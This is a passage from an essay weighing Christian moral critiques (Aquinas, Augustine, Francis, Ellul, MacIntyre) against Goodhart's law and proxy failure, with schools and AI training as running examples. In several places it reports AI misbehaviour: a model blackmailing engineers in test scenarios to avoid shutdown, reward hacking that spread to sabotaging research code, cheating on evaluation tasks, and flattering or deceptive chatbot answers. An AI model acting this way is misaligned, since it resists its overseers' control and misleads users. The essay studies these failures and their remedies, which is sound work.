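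The strongest evidence for the reply concerns fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether badly chosen rewards had encouraged this behavior or whether it came from the *pretrained* model, which has learned from text but has not yet been trained further as an assistant. Anthropic now thinks the behavior came largely from the pretrained model and that later training failed to correct it.

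The cure also sounds like something a moralist would recommend, since reasons and good examples worked better than drill. When Anthropic trained a model on examples in which an AI declined to misbehave, its misconduct rate in tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When researchers rewrote the answers to include the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with far less data. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

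Still, blackmail isn't a Goodhart failure, because the model wasn't raising a score that stood for something else. Anthropic's explanation for why its training had missed the problem is also closer to extremal failure than to vice. Almost all of its alignment training at the time used ordinary chat, which had been enough for models that only chatted but not for models that could use tools and act by themselves.

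A proxy failure did appear when Anthropic tried to fix the blackmail problem. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The school district that Koretz and colleagues studied had the same problem with its mathematics tests.

In reward hacking, a model seems to learn how to cheat from text and to develop the habit when cheating is rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used. The model learned to cheat on them, and then began to do much worse things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and attempting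 to sabotage the code for the study itself.

Here the gaming came first and the apparent malice followed, whereas the ranking claim requires the reverse. This order fits Aquinas's view that repeated acts form habits, and Reilly's thesis that technology can produce a vice rather than merely express one. The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack but no longer went on to the worse behaviour. How the model understood the act seems to have decided whether a wider vice followed, but the model gamed the tasks either way because doing so earned the reward.

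The learned-vice reply also moves the fault away from the designer. If a model cheats because people do, the vice belongs to the people who wrote the text, and a model trained on the same text by a designer with good aims will learn it too. She can add better stories, as Anthropic did, and the evidence suggests that she should. But if she still rewards the model for passing a check, it will get the same reward when it passes by cheating.

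## Is the ignorance behind these failures itself a moral fault?

A designer with good aims may still not know how her proxy will behave once she relies on it. A Christian critic can object that this ignorance is itself a moral fault. If sin damages the mind as well as the will, a designer with rightly ordered loves would also see more clearly and avoid many of these failures.

### A darkened mind

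This reply goes back to Augustine, who writes in *A Treatise on Nature and Grace, against Pelagius* that every soul that sins incurs two penalties, ignorance and difficulty. Ignorance leads people into error, and difficulty leaves them unable to do right even when they see what is right and want to do it. Haratine, in *Sin*, cites the theologian Jesse Couenhoven, who finds in Augustine an inherited "constitutional fault of ignorance and disordered desire". The ranking claim concerns only the disordered desire.

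Modern philosophers have developed the first half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) quotes Alvin Plantinga, who says that sin brings a kind of blindness that affects knowledge of fact as well as value. Knowledge of fact could include how a reward model will behave. But Plantinga is mainly concerned with knowledge of God and of what is worth loving, which is very different from knowing the shape of an error distribution.

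Merold Westphal, whom the same entry discusses, offers a version that yields predictions. His "Law of Inverse Rationality" holds that the more a subject matters to a person's existence, the more sinful desire distorts their thinking about it. If he is right, a head will judge badly whether she is a good teacher but will be better at estimating the error in her test. That seems plausible for heads but doesn't fit the AI cases very well. Nobody at OpenAI had much at stake in whether a boat could circle a lagoon, yet the researchers didn't foresee that it would.

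### A Pharisee in the chatbot

In *Sons of Disobedience and their Machines*, McKenzie (2021) applies the doctrine directly to AI. He proposes that human depravity passes into AI through its programming and stresses that the corruption extends to reason as well as will.

Driscoll (2025), in *AI and the doctrine of sin*, an essay for The Melbourne Anglican, thinks that training models to please people produces something like a Pharisee, outwardly virtuous and inwardly false. In this training, developers pay raters to mark answers as good or bad and reward the model accordingly. When Driscoll asked a chatbot to summarise an evangelistic talk on sin and the cross, it left out every reference to either. In his view, it understood the talk but preferred to give users what they like to hear. He doesn't expect written ethical rules to fix this, because they come from sinful minds too, and he concludes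 that the deepest problem is sin rather than code.

His example looks a lot like a proxy failure, with a faithful summary as the goal and the rater's approval as the proxy. One summary can't establish why the chatbot left things out, but even if he is right about the cause, morally perfect raters could make the same mistake. They would mark the summary down if they had heard the talk, but if they had only the summary, they couldn't tell that anything was missing and might well approve it.

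Sinful raters make errors in a consistent direction. If they would rather not hear about sin, they will mark down the summaries that mention it, and their errors will all push the model towards flattery. Driscoll explains this bias well, and raters with better priorities would reduce it, but they would still make the errors that come from not having heard the talk.

The doctrine also has trouble with the prediction test, because under it everyone is a sinner, including the people who wrote METR's two sets of tasks. It therefore can't explain why o3 cheated so much more on one set than on the other.

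### Finite or fallen?

Christian theology has long distinguished between what people don't know because they are creatures and what they don't know because they are fallen. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas calls the first *nescience*, which is simply not knowing something, and the second *ignorance*, which is lacking knowledge that one has a natural aptitude to have. Only ignorance can be a sin, and only under certain conditions.

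Elsewhere in the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that children in a sinless world would not have known everything from birth. They would have gained knowledge over time, without difficulty, by discovery or learning. Until then they would have had nescience but not ignorance, and even the holy angels had nescience. So a sinless designer could start her career without knowing how reward models behave under optimization pressure.

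Augustine also separates error from guilt. *The Enchiridion* states in a chapter heading that not every error is a sin, and the chapter's doubtful cases include a person who thinks well of a bad man without knowing what he is like. A head who trusts a teaching method that was merely lucky is in much the same position. The next chapter's heading adds that error is always an evil, even when it isn't a sin. On this view, a failure can harm children without being anyone's fault.

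Not every theologian separates finitude from sin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn McCord Adams holds that sin is at bottom an "uncleanness" that comes from the gap between God and any finite being. On her view, this gap follows necessarily from what God and creatures are, not from anyone's choices. A critic could then count even a designer's finitude as sin. But this wouldn't help the critique of efficiency, since no change of priorities could make a designer infinite.

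### Which ignorance excuses?

In *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness*, Aquinas sorts ignorance by its relation to the will. His categories fit designers surprisingly well:

| Kind of ignorance | Aquinas's case | A designer's case | Does it excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concomitant | A man shoots at what he takes for a stag and kills an enemy he wanted dead | A firm doesn't know that its model cheats, but would have sold it anyway | No |
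| Affected | A man wishes not to know, so that he will have an excuse | A manager cancels a test because the result might delay a launch | No, and it can make the fault worse |
| Negligent | A man doesn't take the trouble to learn what he ought to know | A team never gets round to a standard check | Partly |
| Antecedent | An archer takes proper precautions and still kills a passer-by | A team runs every check it should and meets a failure nobody knew about | Yes |

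The first case, like the reform test, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Aquinas says that ignorance causes an act only if knowledge would have prevented it. Someone who kills his father without recognising him, but would have killed him even if he had, acts "in ignorance" and not "through ignorance". By the same reasoning, a firm that would have sold the model even if it had known that the model cheated can't blame its ignorance. The moral critic is right that the firm's priorities explain the sale.

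A designer with good aims would have acted differently if she had known, so her ignorance is a cause of the failure. She is at fault only if she had a duty to know and could have known. Aquinas thinks that everyone must know what their own duty or position requires, but usually need not know geometrical theorems or particular facts. The optimizer's curse is a theorem, and a parent who picks a school by its results has no duty to have heard of it, but someone whose job is to choose reward models for a chatbot with millions of users probably does.

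He also considers people who fail to learn something because of "stress of work", which is common in software development. Being busy doesn't fully excuse them if they could and should have known, but it makes the fault smaller, because they show less contempt than someone who knowingly does wrong. He calls ignorance that study can't overcome "invincible" and says it is never a sin.

This goes against the simplest form of the reply. Even if all human ignorance came from the fall, a particular designer wouldn't be to blame for her share of it. Augustine calls ignorance a penalty of sin, but he says God doesn't hold involuntary ignorance against people, only their failure to try to find out what they don't know. In a chapter on *Sins of Ignorance* from the same treatise, he distinguishes people who made no effort to know from those who want to understand and can't.

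### Adam runs a school

The hardest case for the reply is Adam before the fall, who had no sin. Aquinas says in *Summa Theologiae* that Adam had all the knowledge people can naturally reach, because he was going to teach everyone else, but that he didn't know other people's thoughts, future events that could go either way, or some individual facts, such as the number of pebbles in a stream.

Suppose Adam took over the head's school. He would know all the statistics, including the formula that halves every score. He would probably also know whether practice on old exam papers can teach mathematics, so far as that follows from human nature. He would therefore have much less trouble with causal failures than an ordinary head, which supports the critic.

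As a head teacher, Adam couldn't see whether a particular girl had understood fractions, because that is in her thoughts. He also couldn't know how next year's class would respond to a method, which isn't yet determined, or whether the clerk mistyped a score last Tuesday, which is an incidental fact like the number of pebbles in a stream. The error in a test consists largely of things like these. Adam would still need tests, and if he chose the highest-scoring of a hundred methods, luck would inflate its score as much as it would for any other head teacher.

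In the next article, Aquinas argues that nothing could deceive Adam, who could lack some knowledge but hold "no false opinion". If someone told him a falsehood about the future or about another person's secret thoughts, he would have considered it possible without believing it. So he wouldn't have believed a publisher's sales talk or taken a top score at face value. He would have been less disappointed, but he would still have picked the same method.

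Aquinas is stricter in *The Knowledge of the First Man in the State of Innocence*, which is harder to reconcile with this picture. He says that Adam had no opinions, only certain knowledge. He argues that a mind moved by a "fallible sign" is already disordered, so Adam would never have leaned towards one side of a question without infallible grounds. A test score is a fallible sign. Read strictly, this suggests that Adam wouldn't have used proxies, and that relying on them is a symptom of the fall.

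One possible answer is that the passage is about what Adam believes, not what he does. He could refuse to believe that the top-scoring method is the best and still choose it, because he knows for certain that it has better odds. This goes beyond anything Aquinas wrote, since he had no theory of probability. Adam would also need to know how noisy the test was, and that may be another fact he doesn't know, like the number of pebbles in a stream.

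The other answer is to accept the strict reading. If Adam won't act on scores and has nothing else to go on, he has to choose methods at random, which adds nothing on average. His pupils would then learn less than the pupils of a fallen head who reads the results. A critic could avoid this conclusion by holding that God would have told Adam what he needed to know, a possibility Aquinas mentions. But then today's designers lack divine guidance, and caring less about efficiency wouldn't restore it.

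Adam is also an unusually generous test case, because Aquinas thought his complete natural knowledge was a personal privilege that his descendants wouldn't have inherited. A sinless descendant running the same school might not yet have learned any statistics.

### Pride first, then credulity

The critic's best text is Aquinas's discussion of Eve. The serpent did deceive her, so Aquinas has to explain how someone without sin could be deceived. He answers that she had already sinned inwardly through pride. He cites Augustine, who says she couldn't have believed the serpent if she hadn't already given in to "the love of her own power". In the stricter treatment, Aquinas compares her to people who get carried away listening to flatterers.

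On this account, the disordered love comes first and the false belief follows. This does happen with measures. A head teacher whose school has just had the best scores in the county will find it easy to believe her pupils are learning, and she may be slow to pay for a second test that could prove her wrong. Pride can explain why people trust a good score too much and for too long, including people who sincerely think they care only about the goal. If so, some designers who appear to have sound ends don't have them.

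Pride can't explain all overconfidence. It isn't behind the mistake in Smith and Winkler's simulation, for instance. Pride also doesn't create the gap between score and learning, though a humble school head finds out about it sooner.

### Shooting in fog

In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV says that even the designers of AI systems have only a limited understanding of how those systems work. This could support either side. Better character would not remove some of their ignorance, because no one can follow billions of adjustable numbers one by one.

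On the other hand, these designers know that their understanding is limited. If Aquinas's archer looks up and down the road on a clear day, shoots, and hits someone who steps out from behind a hedge, he is blameless. A second archer, shooting in thick fog, also doesn't know whether anyone is on the road, but he is aware of his ignorance, so he has to do more before he shoots, at the very least shout a warning.

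A designer can test for the failures that people already know about, and this often takes little time. Suppose a head teacher plans to give 200 pupils an hour of old exam papers every week for 40 weeks, or 8,000 hours in total. She thinks there is a one in four chance that this practice teaches them nothing, so she expects to waste 2,000 hours. She could try it on 30 pupils for a month, then give them and 30 others an hour-long test in an unfamiliar format. That would take 60 hours of testing and give her a rough answer. Koretz and colleagues ran a similar check in the district they studied. A head who has read their study and skips the check is negligent, even if she loves her pupils.

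A failure that was innocent when it was new can be negligent once it is well known. Aquinas says that an ignorant person sins only "at the time for acquiring the knowledge". Clark and Amodei had little warning in 2016 that their boat would find the lagoon. Since METR's report of June 2025, a developer who lets a model see its whole scoring function and never checks for cheating has neglected to test for a well-known failure. If the developer skipped the check to meet a launch date, the ranking claim explains the negligence, because the developer put speed above finding out whether the model cheats.

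But a team can test for every failure anyone has described and still meet a new one. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved a way around his test even after he repaired it, and it's hard to say what he had neglected.

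## Would refusing to optimise prevent these failures?

A critic could say that Charles Ofria went wrong before he designed his test, when he set out to control how fast his organisms copied themselves. On this view, his mistake was deciding to optimise at all, so neither a better proxy nor a purer motive would have helped him.

In *Laudato Si'*, Francis provides much of the argument. Paragraph 106 describes a person who uses logical procedures to gain increasing control over an external object. Francis writes that people have always intervened in nature, but for a long time they accepted what it offered, whereas now they try to "extract everything possible" from things. This fairly describes maximising, whatever people want the results for. In paragraph 107 he adds that people have turned the method of science into a way of knowing that shapes their whole lives, sometimes without being aware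 of it.

Someone with an unconscious habit can still have good aims. Suppose a conservation trust wants living woodland and measures the number of trees it plants per pound. Every year it shifts towards the cheapest species and plants them closer together, until it has a million trees and hardly any birds. Nobody at the trust values efficiency above woodland. But paragraph 111 of *Laudato Si'* warns that even the best ecological initiatives can get caught up in the same logic as everything else, and the trust seems a good example. Thomas Storck, in The Distributist Review's *Laudato Si' and the Critique of the Technocratic Paradigm*, describes the habit as treating any difficulty as a problem to solve as cheaply and quickly as possible, without asking whether anyone should solve it.

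This version of the critique passes the persistence test because it implies that people with good priorities will fail too. Paragraph 108 is a partial exception. In it, Francis quotes Guardini's claim that technology advances neither for profit nor for human well-being. That rules out the usual bad motives, but Guardini adds that technology's motive is power. To apply this to the trust, a critic would have to say that the trust's method is a way of seeking power even if its staff don't want any.

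### Ellul without a villain

Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous doesn't depend on such a motive. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, restates it as a claim about people who perform technical operations, because technique doesn't exist apart from them and their machines. Once people have calculated which course is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide, any more than they decide whether 4 is greater than 3. Their solution creates new technical problems, which they also try to solve by technical means. The methods come to depend on one another and spread to every country and nearly every part of life, so nobody can keep the good ones and drop the rest. Eventually people judge technical decisions only by technical standards and not by any outside morality, which Ellul calls moral autonomy.

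Heystee uses this account to criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, who warn that an advanced AI might one day escape human control. In Heystee's view, they are looking for a particular machine that will get out of control in the future, when technology as a whole already has. Heystee avoids the word "rogue", since there is no struggle. Schools and employers train people to be efficient, and most of them cooperate willingly. (Heystee doesn't dismiss the danger from a superintelligent machine, and defers to the experts on how likely it is.)

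The head teacher fits this picture, though she isn't vain. She learned in training to choose methods by their results, her education authority asks for results, and whoever replaces her will probably do the same.

But Ellul is describing methods that work. Heystee says that people who choose the efficient course win wars, make more goods and save energy, and that this success leads them to extend it to new areas. Ellul's complaint is that efficient methods crowd out other ends, whereas in a Goodhart failure the method doesn't achieve the end its user chose it for. Ellul would see that failure as one more technical problem awaiting a technical solution, which is how researchers went on to treat it. When reward models failed, developers turned to rubrics, and when chatbots learned to exploit the rubrics, Yang and colleagues tried randomly leaving out parts of the rubrics.

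It is less clear that anyone could act on the critique. Heystee expects calls to pause AI research to have little effect while society is organised around efficiency, which makes "refuse to optimise" rather useless advice. Ellul could still be right about the cause, since a drought can explain a failed harvest that no farmer could have prevented. He does allow that society might change direction if enough individuals resist. Francis is more hopeful. He says people are free to limit and direct technology, and gives the example of cooperatives of small producers that choose less polluting methods.

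Francis doesn't want people to refuse all optimisation. In paragraph 22 he recommends using non-renewable resources as little as possible and "maximizing their efficient use". So it seems fairer to test a more moderate reply, that people should optimise much less hard than they do.

### Choosing between two

The table shows what is left of each mechanism when there is very little optimisation pressure.

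| Mechanism | A case with little or no search | What restraint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The head picks the higher-scoring of two methods | She loses less to luck, but also gains less |
| Causal | She adds one hour of test practice that teaches nothing | She wastes less time, but the score still misleads her |
| Extremal | A legal-reasoning model gets worse between the first two measurements | It usually removes much of the failure |
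| Adversarial | A school admits any child who lives within a mile, and some parents borrow an address | Very little, unless the stakes fall too |

When the head tries two methods, the higher score averages 0.80 in the earlier model, and half of that, 0.40, is learning. If she could see learning directly, she would get 0.56. She picks the worse method a quarter of the time. Trying two methods instead of a hundred cuts the learning she loses to luck from about 0.7 to less than 0.2, but her pupils would learn 1.37 more if she tried the hundred and accepted the larger loss.

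Causal failure can occur without any search. A farmer who pours one cup of water into his rain gauge misleads himself about the rainfall as surely as if he had filled it.

The school's admissions rule depends on whether a family lives within a mile, so nobody has to maximise anything. Parents still cheat because a place is worth having and they know the rule. The heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had no target to meet either, but their death rates were published.

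The critic's case is strongest for extremal failure. If the conservation trust had stopped after its first thousand trees, it would probably still have birds. The moderate reply also does fairly well on the prediction test here, since someone who knew only how hard two similar projects were pushing the same proxy could sensibly guess which would end up in unfamiliar conditions.

### Stopping in time

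The simplest way engineers limit optimisation is *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Manheim and Garrabrant's measure of optimisation pressure is a threshold, *c*, so a satisficer can be seen as an optimiser with a low *c*. MIRI notes that a satisficing AI might still build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold. Likewise, a head teacher who needs only an average score of 60 could hire a tutoring company that cares only about scores.

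*Early stopping* means ending optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping when the gold score peaked would have kept all of the gain, but the researchers could find that peak only because they had a gold score.

Neth suggests a version he calls "chill optimization" for people who have no such score. The designer builds the best proxy she can and starts to optimise. She can't measure V, but she has some overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse. If they get worse, she stops, tries to build a better proxy, and starts again.

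In the world of happiness and beauty that starts at (3, 3), a designer who noticed at once when V began to fall from its peak of 6.58 would keep nearly all of the gain. But Neth warns that the effects may be delayed. If she notices a year late and the optimiser gives up one unit of beauty a year, V will have fallen back to its starting value of 6.00 by the time she stops it. At two units a year, V will have fallen to 5.17.

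This is a good argument for going slowly, which recent popes have recommended for other reasons. The Distributist Review quotes Francis saying that slower production and consumption can sometimes lead to another kind of progress. In an encyclical published in May 2026, Leo XIV asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Neither pope mentions proxies, but people who can't see damage until a year after it happens will do less of it if they move slowly.

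Neth acknowledges other weaknesses in his proposal. V may fall from the first step. It may also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, and then the designer would stop a process that was helping. With an AI system, she also needs the system to let her switch it off. Neth thinks this is probably easier to arrange than a perfect proxy.

He considers two other remedies and finds them harder to use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a designer can reach the best possible state if she keeps changing the proxy so that it tracks the features that currently matter most and least to V, relative to the resources they use, while everything else stays fixed. But she would have to measure V to identify those features, and then she wouldn't need a proxy. The other remedy is to give up on proxies and only ensure that an agent's preferences are consistent. Neth replies that an AI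 with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone.

His conclusion is close to the critic's. He argues that people who make decisions by maximising some function, as in cost-benefit analysis, will often defeat their own purposes in the long run. He adds that proxies might be fine if nobody optimises too hard.

### Drawing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more exact form of restraint called *quantilisation*. A quantiliser starts from a list of actions weighted by how likely people are to take them. It ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantiliser draws from the top tenth.

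Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely, with scores from 1 to 1,000. Each action does as many units of good as its score, but the highest-scoring one also does 1,000 units of harm that the score leaves out.

| How the system chooses | Average good | Average hidden harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Draws from the top tenth | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
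| Draws from the whole list | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |

The maximiser always takes the harmful action, causing a harm of 1,000. The quantiliser takes it once in a hundred draws, so its average harm is 10, which is 99% less. It also achieves about 5% less good than the maximiser.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this works in general. Let D(*a*) be the chance that a person takes action *a*, and Q(*a*) the chance that the quantiliser does. Since the quantiliser only discards actions from the bottom of the list and shares out their probability among the rest, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *h* is the hidden harm and is never negative, then

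$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[h]$$

With *q* = 0.1, the quantiliser does at most ten times as much hidden harm as ordinary behaviour, and exactly ten times as much in the example. The limit holds for every action, so it is stricter than the training penalty Kwa and colleagues studied.

The guarantee covers scores that overstate performance. Carey shows that if a score can overstate performance only by a limited amount but understate it by any amount, a designer gets a better guarantee from either plain imitation of people or plain maximising. If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only imitation offers any guarantee.

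Carey also tried the method on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1% of human attempts. In the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

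*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) describes an agent that gets false reward readings in some states. The agent explores every state it can reach, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on the share of states that give false readings. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state in a hundred gives a false reading, the best cut-off is 0.9. The agent loses very little when false readings are rare.

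Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is that risk can multiply across steps. If some harm needs three particular steps in a row, a system that draws from the top tenth at each step can be up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as a person to take all three. It is also not obvious how to build a quantiliser at scale. Carey's versions only copied the best human attempts at a game, and a discussion in the newsletter of the research group Forethought describes training a quantiliser as an open problem.

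The method also depends on ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. If what people usually do causes 50 units of hidden harm on average, a 0.1-quantiliser may cause up to 500. Francis thinks that much of what people usually do in a modern economy is harmful, so he has reason to doubt this assumption. A critic could still take encouragement from Carey's games, where copying people often worked at least as well as trying to improve on them.

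### What the head does instead

A critic may find all this irrelevant, since satisficers and quantilisers still rank outcomes by a score. Francis says in paragraph 111 that seeking only a technical remedy for each problem hides the deeper ones. Perhaps the head should give up scores entirely.

She would still have to choose how to teach fractions. The friars could leave part of their garden alone because nobody had to decide anything about it, but she can't leave a class untaught. Suppose she sits in on lessons and keeps the method that impresses her most. Her impression is also learning plus error, because she may mistake a cheerful class for one that understands. If that error has a variance of 4, compared with 1 for the test, the method she picks from her hundred will add 1.12 on average instead of 1.77. If she uses both the test and her impression, weighting each by its reliability, and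 their errors are independent, the average rises to 1.87.

The critic can answer that good judgement is more than a noisier test. Aquinas calls it prudence, the virtue of judging rightly what to do in a particular case. A prudent head teacher can ask why a score is high. If she learns that the teacher of the top class had seen the exam paper in advance, she ignores that class's result, whereas under a fixed rule she would copy its methods. She can also notice that an hour of old exam papers taught only the layout of the questions, or that children have stopped asking anything in class.

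This is a strong answer to causal failure and a decent one to extremal failure, because the head has found evidence that the score left out. Francis describes prudent judgement in much the same way. In paragraph 135, on genetically modified crops, he asks for a judgement that considers "all the pertinent variables", and for more independent research to inform it. If the head could consider every pertinent variable, the theorem about omitted features wouldn't apply to her, but some of those variables are in her pupils' minds, where she can't observe them directly.

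In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that particular cases are infinite in number and that human reason can't grasp them all. Experience reduces them to a limited number of things that usually happen, which he thinks is enough for human prudence. But what usually happens is a pattern in past cases, and that pattern can fail in an unusual case, just as a test score can.

Adversaries are also harder to avoid than the critic might hope. A head with no published rule is difficult to game at first, but after a few terms her teachers will know what kind of lesson she likes to see, and some will stage one whenever she visits. Something similar has happened with chatbots. The people who rate their answers often judge one answer at a time, and Neth cites research in which models became flattering and deceptive because users liked them that way. The critic could fairly reply that someone glancing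 at a chatbot's answer is hardly exercising prudence.

### A hundred million cases a day

Prudent judgement takes time. A head teacher with twelve classrooms can visit each of them every fortnight, but an education authority with 400 schools has to send inspectors. It then needs a way to tell which inspectors judge well, and unless somebody goes back to the classrooms with them, it will probably use a proxy.

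The problem is far worse for AI. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and a prudent person needs two minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take 3.3 million hours a day, or more than 400,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A smaller group has to judge a sample and train a system to predict its verdicts on the rest, which is how developers make a reward model.

Leo XIV wouldn't accept a machine as the judge. According to The Tablet's *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'*, he writes that such systems have no moral conscience and bear no responsibility for consequences. He calls for prudence about AI, but in the same sentence he asks for "rigorous evaluation", and then for legal frameworks and independent oversight. Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* adds independent audits to the list and also quotes his warning against people who regard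 themselves as "a project to be optimized". Auditors need something to measure, and Strathern's version of Goodhart's law was about audits, so Leo's remedies could fail in the same ways as the systems they are meant to check.

Somebody has to choose *q*, and prudence can guide that choice at any scale because it comes up only once for each system. In the example with 1,000 actions, drawing from the top tenth beats drawing from the whole list as long as the hidden harm is below 50,000. Above that, the designer would do better not to rank the actions at all. She can't learn the size of the hidden harm from the score, and a new system may have no past cases to consult, so she has to judge how bad a harm she hasn't thought of might be.

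## Does Goodhart's law assume that value is a quantity?

The quantiliser example weighed good against hidden harm as if both could be measured in the same units. A critic can object to that step, and to every earlier calculation that used V. Once the goal is a number, the only remaining question is how closely a measure tracks it. If the good isn't a number, a designer who writes it as V has already adopted the habit that Christian critics object to, however well she ranks her goods.

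### An hour of choir or an hour of mathematics

Suppose the head teacher has a spare hour on Friday afternoons and could use it for choir or for extra mathematics. After a week's thought, she can't say that either is better. They might be equally good, but then any small improvement ought to settle the matter. When the music teacher offers ten more minutes of singing, the head is as undecided as before. So it seems that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either. They are *incommensurable*, meaning that there is no common scale on which to weigh them. (A statistician could reply that she just doesn't know their values, which would leave her equally undecided.)

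John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, and Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher, think morally significant choices are generally like this. In their theory, people pursue several basic goods for their own sake, and none of these is an amount of something more basic. According to Shea, lists of these goods usually include life and health, knowledge, work and play, the appreciation of beauty, friendship, and religion. Finnis adds that even two options within one basic good can be incommensurable, so the head can't escape the problem by caring only about knowledge.

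In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez (1983) describes parents choosing between a leisurely family breakfast on Thanksgiving morning and getting the children dressed early for a special liturgy. He says that no comparison of benefits will tell them which is better. He also rejects the reply that a rough estimate would do, because an estimate is a guess based on experience with measurements, and people can't estimate something if they can't describe how they might measure it.

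Grisez is arguing against *proportionalism*, which judges acts by their proportion of good to bad. Not every Christian ethicist rejects it. Hallett, in *Greater Good*, defends a norm he calls Value Maximization against Finnis and Grisez. Shea notes that natural law theorists are divided, and that some propose a hierarchy of goods.

### Jane's second house

*Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)* (Boyle, Grisez and Finnis, 1990) argues that moral choice is incompatible with calculating the greater good. It discusses Jane, who can buy a second house or give the money to the poor. If giving offered every benefit of the house and more, she would have no reason to buy it, though she might still do so on impulse. A moral theory would then have no conflict of reasons to settle. But the house might bring family holidays and a closer marriage, which giving the money away would not,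 and Jane has a choice because the benefits of the two options are "simply different".

The argument depends on a strict sense of "greater", in which a greater good includes whatever it is greater than. A proportionalist would say that saving twenty lives can outweigh a family holiday without including the good of the holiday. Jane would then have a reason to buy the house and a better reason not to. So the argument seems to rule out outweighing by definition, and Grisez's point about estimates is harder to answer.

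Incommensurability is also a problem for the ranking claim. If nobody can say that learning is a greater good than friendship, it isn't obvious how anyone can rank efficiency too high. Grisez answers that instrumental goods, such as money, don't fulfil anyone in themselves and so belong below the goods they serve. He can therefore criticise a head teacher who puts efficiency above learning, but he can't use a comparison of value to criticise her for choosing mathematics over choir.

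### MacIntyre's manager

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar view through the history of ethics. Mars Hill Audio's *The roots of the indignant self righteousness of protest in modern politics* reproduces a passage in which he calls utility a fiction. Bentham could talk about adding up pleasures and pains, but MacIntyre thinks that once later utilitarians recognised how varied people's aims are, the idea of adding them up had "no clear sense".

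MacIntyre (1981), in *After Virtue*, also counts managerial effectiveness among the "central fictions of the age". Managers see themselves as morally neutral experts who can find the most efficient means to any end. Beabout (2020), in *MacIntyre and Business Ethics*, quotes his remark that the manager "treats ends as given". MacIntyre doubts both the neutrality and the expertise. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* cites his claim that managers have no sound stock of law-like generalizations. That is very close to Goodhart's remark about regularities that collapse under pressure, and a central banker steering by a monetary aggregate would have been a good example for him. But MacIntyre's claim is about controlling people, so it doesn't cover specification gaming by a robot arm stacking Lego.

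MacIntyre was kinder to managers later. Church Life Journal describes his praise for W. Edwards Deming, who persuaded Japanese carmakers to make teams responsible for whole cars. Before that, each worker had repeated one operation while inspectors monitored quality. MacIntyre says things then went "much better both for the cars and for the workers". He judges one arrangement better than the other without giving a number or weighing cars against workers.

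### How much of V do the results need?

The proof of the omitted-features theorem uses only the proxy and the limits on resources, not V. Neth notes that the features needn't be dimensions of value, so they could be hours in a school timetable. A head teacher who maximises scores in mathematics and reading will then end up with no choir, and we can show this without assigning a value to an hour of singing.

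Finnis accepts that resources are limited. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* (1999) quotes him as saying that concentrating on some basic values will "indirectly impoverish, inhibit, or interfere with" others.

Some goods may fall outside the theorem. Grisez describes a dedicated nurse whose bond with her patients exists mainly in their commitment to each other, and he complains that proportionalists miss this because they look for measurable benefits. If a commitment uses no resources, an optimiser gains nothing by removing it. Her time at the bedside does use resources, so the theorem applies to that.

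To call the loss of the choir bad, the head has to make some comparison. Boyle and colleagues accept one kind, in which anyone may discard an option if another offers all its benefits and more. Suppose the present timetable has five hours of mathematics and three of choir. It beats a wasteful one with four hours of mathematics and two of choir. But the timetable that maximises scores has eight hours of mathematics and no choir. Because the present timetable offers less mathematics, this rule alone doesn't let the head call the score-maximising one worse. She can't even say that the score-maximising timetable falls short of the best, because no timetable improves on it in one subject without taking time from the other.

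Neth's two balance conditions require more than Boyle and colleagues' rule, but much less than a quantity. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and the rest needn't be in any order. Actual Balance requires only the judgement that the present school is better than any feasible school without a choir, so it doesn't depend on there being a best school, which a critic may doubt. The ordering can be incomplete, so the head may have no view on whether six hours of mathematics and two of choir would be better than what she has now.

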